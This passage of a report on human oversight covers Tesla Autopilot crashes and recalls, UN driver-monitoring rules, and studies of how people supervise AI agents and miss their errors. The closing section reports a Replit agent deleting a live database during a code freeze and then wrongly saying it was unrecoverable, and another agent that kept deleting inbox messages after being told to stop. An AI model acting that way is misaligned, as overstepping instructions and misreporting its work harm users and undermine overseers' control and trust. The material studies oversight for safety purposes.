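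NHTSA also didn't issue the guidelines especially quickly, though advice should be quicker to issue than a rule. NHTSA (2014) planned them in three phases, and NHTSA (2016) did not propose the second, for phones and other portable devices, until more than three years after finishing the first.

The guidelines limit how much attention a device can require from a driver. Autopilot created a different problem, because it can require almost no attention for long stretches and then require the driver to respond within seconds.

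### What the Autopilot crashes had in common

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 467 of them into three types. In most of the others, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully engaged, or the data were inconclusive.

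In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

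More than half of the drivers therefore had at least five seconds to respond. But in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

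Autopilot had monitored these drivers as designed, and they had met Tesla's criteria for attention. An inspector who checked only whether this monitoring took place would have found nothing wrong.

In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. They turned the wheel hard enough to cancel it, but the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The drivers had a working override, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, but apparently didn't realise they had used it. Herrmann's proposal that interfaces clearly show when an intervention begins addresses this problem. In the remaining 145 crashes, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road.

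NHTSA also found that when a driver adjusted the steering, the other manufacturers' systems it tested paused and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with allowing its system to operate in many situations. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors tend to use words such as "assist".

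The crash figures are good evidence of how supervision fails but not of how often, because they leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla's cars mostly reported only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Drivers of ordinary cars also hit things they should have seen, and the analysis doesn't compare them with drivers using driver assistance.

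### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, and a poorly designed warning can be one, so NHTSA did not need a specific rule on driver monitoring. The FCA similarly relies on general duties.

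In its summary of the closed Tesla investigation, NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable driver misuse. Tesla could not simply blame the drivers, because when a company can predict that people will stop paying attention, their inattention becomes a problem with its product.

The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

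- Larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights, on roads other than highways.
- A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whom the system repeatedly has to cut off.
- An optional setting under which an accidental steering override also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises what has happened.

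By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 per cent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a garage are likely to reach that share of owners. But the figure measures only installation, and drivers of updated cars may still be inattentive.

NHTSA doubted early on that the update was enough. On 25 April 2024 it opened a second inquiry after finding 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types from the original investigation (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). NHTSA's test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was obscured. On cars already on the road, the setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default and drivers could change it even while driving, so those who most needed it could leave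 it off.

Twenty crashes show that the update did not prevent every accident, but without mileage figures they don't show whether it prevented any. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures in May 2024, along with weekly counts of warnings in cars with and without the update. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the recall, the best known over human oversight, worked.

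### Five seconds, then a warning

American regulators mostly intervene after crashes. Under United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. These UN rules apply in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States.

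The car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It tracks where the driver is looking, and can use head position if it can't detect the eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The driver has to look back at a relevant area, such as the road, for at least 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again. Manufacturers also need a strategy for drivers who keep glancing back and forth.

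At speeds above 10 km/h, the regulation sets a deadline for each step. The distances in the table assume a car travelling at 120 km/h whose driver never looks back at the road.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 267 metres |
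| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 433 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 metres |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The car must show a visual warning after five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must warn with sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin the safe stop at most ten seconds after that.

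If the car can change lanes by itself, it should try to stop in a slower or emergency lane when that is safe. A driver who causes more than one of these stops can't switch the system on again during the same trip. The previous rules allowed a minute without hands on the wheel, after which the system simply switched itself off (Mütze, 2024, *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*). The system did not have to check the driver's eyes.

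Regulation 171 also includes an approval prompt, which Article 14 requires only for biometric identification. When a lane change needs the driver's confirmation, the car has to display the proposal, allow enough time for an answer and stay in its lane if none comes. If the driver agrees, the car has to check that the lane is still clear and the reason for moving still exists. It may only propose a manoeuvre for a justifiable reason, which should limit the number of prompts. The system is off each time the driver starts the car, so permission to assist does not carry over between trips.

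### From a design idea to a laboratory test

"Keep the driver attentive" is a design goal that nobody can measure directly. UNECE made part of it measurable by choosing an observable sign of inattention, defining which directions count as looking away, and setting a time limit and a required response. A tester can drive at 80 km/h on a closed track, look at the dashboard and time the warning. If the warning comes after seven seconds, the car fails.

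The regulation's wording reflects how testable each requirement is. "Shall" marks requirements that a system is always expected to meet, including in tests. "Shall aim to" marks those it may not be able to meet in some circumstances, and "shall be designed to" marks those an authority can verify more easily by examining the design. The time limits use a plain "shall", but the introduction uses only "shall aim to" for preventing misuse by drivers who trust the system too much.

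The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, must carry out or witness the tests. The authority can later inspect production and withdraw the approval if the cars no longer conform. Manufacturers must report serious crashes as soon as practical. At least once a year, they must also report how often the system had to stop the car because the driver was unresponsive.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, unsuccessfully asked for a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, instead of five. Mütze, who works for ETSC, cites a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, plus 1.5 in exceptional situations. According to Mütze, the five-second limit was justified as a simplification of this formula, but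 it made the total for exceptional situations the normal limit.

The binding limit is therefore two and a half times the one that research supports as safe. Some leniency may be justified, because drivers might learn to ignore a car that warned them about every two-second glance, much as users tune out an agent's approval prompts. But that doesn't explain why the EU's own figure of 3.5 seconds would have been too strict.

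ETSC did get the dashboard provision changed. An early draft might have let drivers stare at a touchscreen without a warning if the screen also displayed driving information. ETSC proposed excluding the dashboard from the areas that count as relevant to driving, and the drafters accepted. This is much clearer evidence of an outside group's influence than anyone has for the European standard on human oversight.

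By contrast, nothing indicates that the UN limit came from NHTSA's guidelines. Both count seconds of looking away, but NHTSA's two-second limit restricts what a device can require of a driver, whereas the UN's five seconds are how long a driver can look away before the car responds.

The EU's rules on distraction warnings have since become the basis for a UN regulation. Thirty-five parties voted for it and none against, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

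### Fewer confirmations from 2026

The rules on driver assistance are already becoming more permissive. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes amendments that let a car start some manoeuvres, such as overtaking, without asking the driver. They also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel on motorways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The parties to the 1958 agreement behind these UN rules adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Commission (2025) explains that such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months. These could therefore not apply before December 2026.

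OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar change when they stopped expecting users to approve every step. In both cases, better automation left fewer decisions to the person, and monitoring had to compensate. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring driver assistance systems too close to fully automated driving. The driver would still be legally responsible for manoeuvres the car initiated.

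ETSC also complained that Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency to investigate these crashes. That is slightly exaggerated, since manufacturers have to report serious crashes to the authority that approved the car. But a central agency can find patterns that no single accident report would reveal, as NHTSA did when it compared hundreds of crashes across several years.

### Whether attention warnings work

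There is fairly good evidence that drivers become less attentive as they get used to automation. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers experienced with these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Another 2021 study, by Reagan and colleagues, found that the longer people used such a system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. A short test with new users could therefore make a system look safer than it is.

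Drivers can also adapt to the monitoring itself. In some cars, a weight on the steering wheel is enough to make the system register a driver's hands. This is deliberate, but the Autopilot crashes suggest that drivers can pass a check without meaning to cheat, because a person can rest a hand on the wheel and still not see a truck in their path.

An eye-tracking check is harder to satisfy by accident and is a closer measure of attention, but it can't establish whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that current systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". ETSC considers this the main weakness of the hands-off rules, which depend heavily on the camera.

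It is much less certain whether warnings reduce crashes. The closest to a direct test is NHTSA's check of the Autopilot update, which found no change in when warnings began under one condition. The check measured the software's behavior rather than drivers', and it doesn't rule out a benefit from the larger text or the suspensions. The studies by Dunn, Reagan and their colleagues measure distraction rather than collisions, and they concern the effect of automation more than that of warnings.

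A convincing study would compare crashes per kilometre in similar cars with stronger and weaker monitoring, on similar roads. The annual reports under Regulation 171 could eventually help, because they include the distance driven with the system active and the number of stops for unresponsive drivers. But fewer stops could mean either that drivers are paying more attention or that they have learned how briefly they can look up to reset the timer.

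### What an agent's designer could borrow

The safe stop is probably the most useful idea for software agents. Under Regulation 171, if the driver ignores the attention warnings, the car escalates them and then stops. When a manoeuvre needs the driver's confirmation, silence doesn't count as consent. A booking agent could treat an unanswered question about a non-refundable fare the same way, by reminding the traveller and then releasing the seat instead of buying it. A laboratory could test this by leaving the agent's question unanswered and recording what the agent does.

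An agent could also recheck that an approved action still makes sense before taking it, as the car must before making a lane change the driver has confirmed. If the traveller agrees to a fare of 90 euros and the price rises to 140 before the agent pays, the earlier consent should no longer count.

The Autopilot case also suggests that a regulator should consider what an agent is allowed to do together with how well it is supervised. Weak checks on the driver might have done less harm in a system that worked only on quiet motorways. A company that lets its coding agent delete databases needs better evidence of supervision than one whose agent can only suggest changes.

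The thresholds themselves transfer poorly to agents. Every driver has roughly the same task, and the main hazard is a collision with something that an attentive person can usually see, so a regulator can specify where the driver should look and how quickly the car should respond. An agent might book flights and then rewrite a company's payroll software, and there is no single place on the screen that its user should always watch. A camera could confirm that a programmer was looking at the agent's code, but not that they had noticed an error that would pay every employee twice. Automation bias can also cause people to miss such errors even when they are looking straight at them.

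Driving and supervising an AI agent also differ in timescale. A driver needs to react within seconds, whereas a programmer may need an hour to understand what an agent wrote in a minute. People can't realistically pay continuous attention to an agent that runs for days, and a rule requiring them to would mostly lead them to watch a screen without supervising the agent effectively.

Stopping is also simpler for a car than for an AI agent. A car stopped in an emergency lane is reasonably safe whatever the purpose of the trip, but whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. If it stops after cancelling a family's old flights and before booking new ones, the family has no flight home.

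## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

People who supervise AI agents miss many of the agents' mistakes, including dangerous ones, and are often confident when they miss them. They catch more when the interface shows what an action will do or when something visibly fails. The evidence comes from records of real use, mostly Anthropic's, and from experiments, most of them small and recent.

### How often users say yes

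Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, however. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command halfway through the work, because it describes the work in ordinary language before it starts. But users may also reject a plan over taste, so not every rejection means they caught a mistake.

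Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

As users gain experience, they give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of its turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users.

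Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users may also interrupt without having spotted an error. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

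The same study estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, or about 8,000, were irreversible. People also seemed to be less involved in complex work. They had some part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement.

Anthropic concludes from this that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but other research suggests that frequent approval prompts work poorly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290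 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31.

Approval rates alone can't show how careful people are. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of prompts, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100 per cent. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous.

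### One dangerous command

For an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

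The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the automatic check the default. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. A year earlier, it had presented approval before each change as the default. The approval step was one of the few safeguards an outsider could easily test, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to replace it.

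The automatic check makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

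Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with the experiment, because carefully reviewing one major change is a different task from answering dozens of prompts a day.

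### What a more informative prompt changes

Many approval prompts give people little information for judging what an agent is about to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a comparison of approval designs, reports that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but a person who approves it also approves everything inside the script.

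*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people catch an agent's mistakes. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The user can discover this only by connecting the request to earlier steps.

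Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
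| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but people took twice as long to decide and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, those two prompts each led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

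These results may overstate how well the prompts work, because every second request was unsafe and the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. An agent's real user may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

Another approach is to have people decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance for 12 dollars or reading private messages. People who approved or refused each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach.

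A different group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6 per cent). The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action.

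Yan's experiment doesn't establish why the rule-setters were more permissive. Writing a rule may have made them feel protected. Yan also recruited some of them separately, so the groups were not fully random, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. But the "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 actions without further attention from anyone.

### Watching an agent browse

An approval prompt covers a single action, but an overseer may also have to judge a whole task from the agent's account of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The team included Saleema Amershi, the lead author of Microsoft's 2019 guidelines. Magentic-UI already had most of the controls that later guidance recommends. Users could edit the plan, take over the browser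 and approve irreversible actions.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks at once. When asked to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, person and agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket, although the browser showed two.

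The team then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Even so, it is a warning that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Microsoft's list and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both call for explaining what a system did and why. These explanations may also become less complete, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems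 without visible reasoning.

Supervision helped more in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. Yet 66 per cent of supervisors said they had seen nothing manipulative, compared with 59 per cent of people working alone, so the agent itself was probably responsible for part of the improvement. Supervisors divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and they felt less in control.

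### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what prompts people to look closely at an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a defect that the tests did not reveal in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

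Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but a single success may be enough to restore misplaced trust.

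Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing an overseer should therefore probably value the ability to do the work over experience delegating it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' gaze and heart activity. Neither reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, so the gaze monitoring that regulators require in cars would be a poor test of whether someone is reviewing code properly. The time participants spent and the share of it without typing were more informative, presumably because people were reading or thinking when they weren't typing.

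### Advice that discriminates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on human overseers to protect people's fundamental rights, among other things. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers do this, using AI systems that gave advice rather than acting as agents. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

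About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the generic system discriminated against them. Those advised by the fair system treated men and women equally but still preferred Germans.

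Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Simple automation bias therefore doesn't explain their decisions. They overrode recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic system's bias still influenced their choices. A company could pass a test for automation bias, such as the one planned in the draft European standard, and still have overseers who discriminate.

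In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, which overseers often never find out.

EU Policy Lab (2025) summarised the study as evidence that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals chose between strangers for a few euros, so they may have cared less than they would about a real colleague or customer. But they were the kind of people employers and banks would appoint as overseers, and they had received an explicit warning.

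### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machines, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require that officials be able to override the machine, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

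The argument begins with evidence that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to wrong advice, override correct advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is, and explanations don't consistently help. A policy that depends on their judgement therefore can't provide the protection it is supposed to.

Green then argues that the promise of human oversight does harm because it legitimises flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that often mistakes honest claimants for fraudsters. The agency would find it hard to defend using the software on its own. But if a caseworker has to sign each decision, the agency can present the system as safe without making it more accurate.

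The caseworker also becomes a convenient person to blame. If a family wrongly loses its benefits, the developer can say that its software only gave advice, and the agency can say that the caseworker should have noticed the mistake. The people who chose and built the system escape responsibility, and the caseworker is blamed despite having had little power over its design.

Green proposes making institutions justify a system before they use it, not removing people from decisions. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

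Defenders of oversight rules can point out that people are better at some kinds of oversight than others. People notice visible failures, and better prompts substantially reduce unsafe approvals. Review in advance also has limits, particularly for agents, and public approval is hard to apply to a private company that wants to buy a coding agent.

The criticism that human oversight shifts blame onto the reviewer applies only partly to the EU AI Act. The Act fines providers and deployers rather than the employee who approves the system's output, and it separately requires providers to make their systems accurate. A company can still discipline that employee. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works still holds, because the experiments show that its effectiveness depends on the task and the interface. A provider that relies on a human reviewer should be able to say what share of planted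 errors such reviewers catch.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Green's argument treats human weaknesses largely as given. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents worsens these weaknesses, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

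A programmer who delegates most coding to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, question assumptions and work through problems. According to Mitchell and her co-authors, reviewing the agent's code requires these abilities. As these abilities fade, the programmer relies more on surface signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or a passed test. People who learn a trade with agents may never acquire them.

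They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries over accurate ones, which would make the next user's review even harder.

Some of the proposed remedies are for developers. An interface could have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or ask them at a high-stakes moment what assumption their approval depends on. It could group related changes for review instead of interrupting users for each one. It could also plant known errors to test whether users still notice them.

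The remaining measures would fall to employers, who could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Employers should also avoid choosing overseers who benefit when the output is approved, and stop rewarding sheer volume. Mitchell and her co-authors accept that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data.

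To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Others object that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They consider these necessary but not enough, because a good log doesn't help someone who is too tired or too inexpert to use it.

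The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that the law already requires oversight. Training on human preferences doesn't remove the need for oversight either, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers missed more as a session went on, but that decline might disappear after a night's sleep. The studies cited for skill loss include self-reports and a measurement of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. Some results suggest that people improve. In the programming study, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after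 seeing how their earlier solutions had performed.

A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study empirically how people oversee AI in real settings. Most of the remedies are easy enough to try before those results are in, and some evidence already supports feedback on past decisions.

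### The database a Replit agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. Lemkin publicly reported that the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

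The instruction was clear, but nothing enforced it. Yan describes a similar case: a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Such an instruction is part of the text a language model takes into account, and the model can fail to follow it.

A prompt could have warned Lemkin that the command would delete the live database and told him whether he could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing how recoverable an action is, with stronger warnings when it is hard to reverse. The warning would have worked only if Lemkin had read it, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A stop button would have helped little because deletion can take less than a second. A visible restore function would have helped more, since Lemkin at first had to rely on the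 agent's claim that recovery was impossible.

An access restriction works even when no one is watching the agent. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, or if its login had not allowed it to delete live records, the live records would have been safe even with Lemkin asleep. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

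Automatic checks also work while the user is asleep, but they have to assess each action and can get it wrong. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring system to block suspicious actions. For one agent, the share of test cases that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by what they can do, and found that it would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A login without permission to delete avoids such errors if someone has set it up correctly.

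Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of the system as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Someone also has to review the agent's finished changes carefully before transferring them to the live database. But the reviewer makes one decision about a complete change instead of answering hundreds of prompts while the agent works.

Access restrictions also can't catch mistakes in work that the agent is allowed to do. A programmer can stop an agent from deleting the payroll database by withholding permission, but if the agent's job is to write the payroll software, no permission setting will reveal that the software calculates overtime incorrectly.
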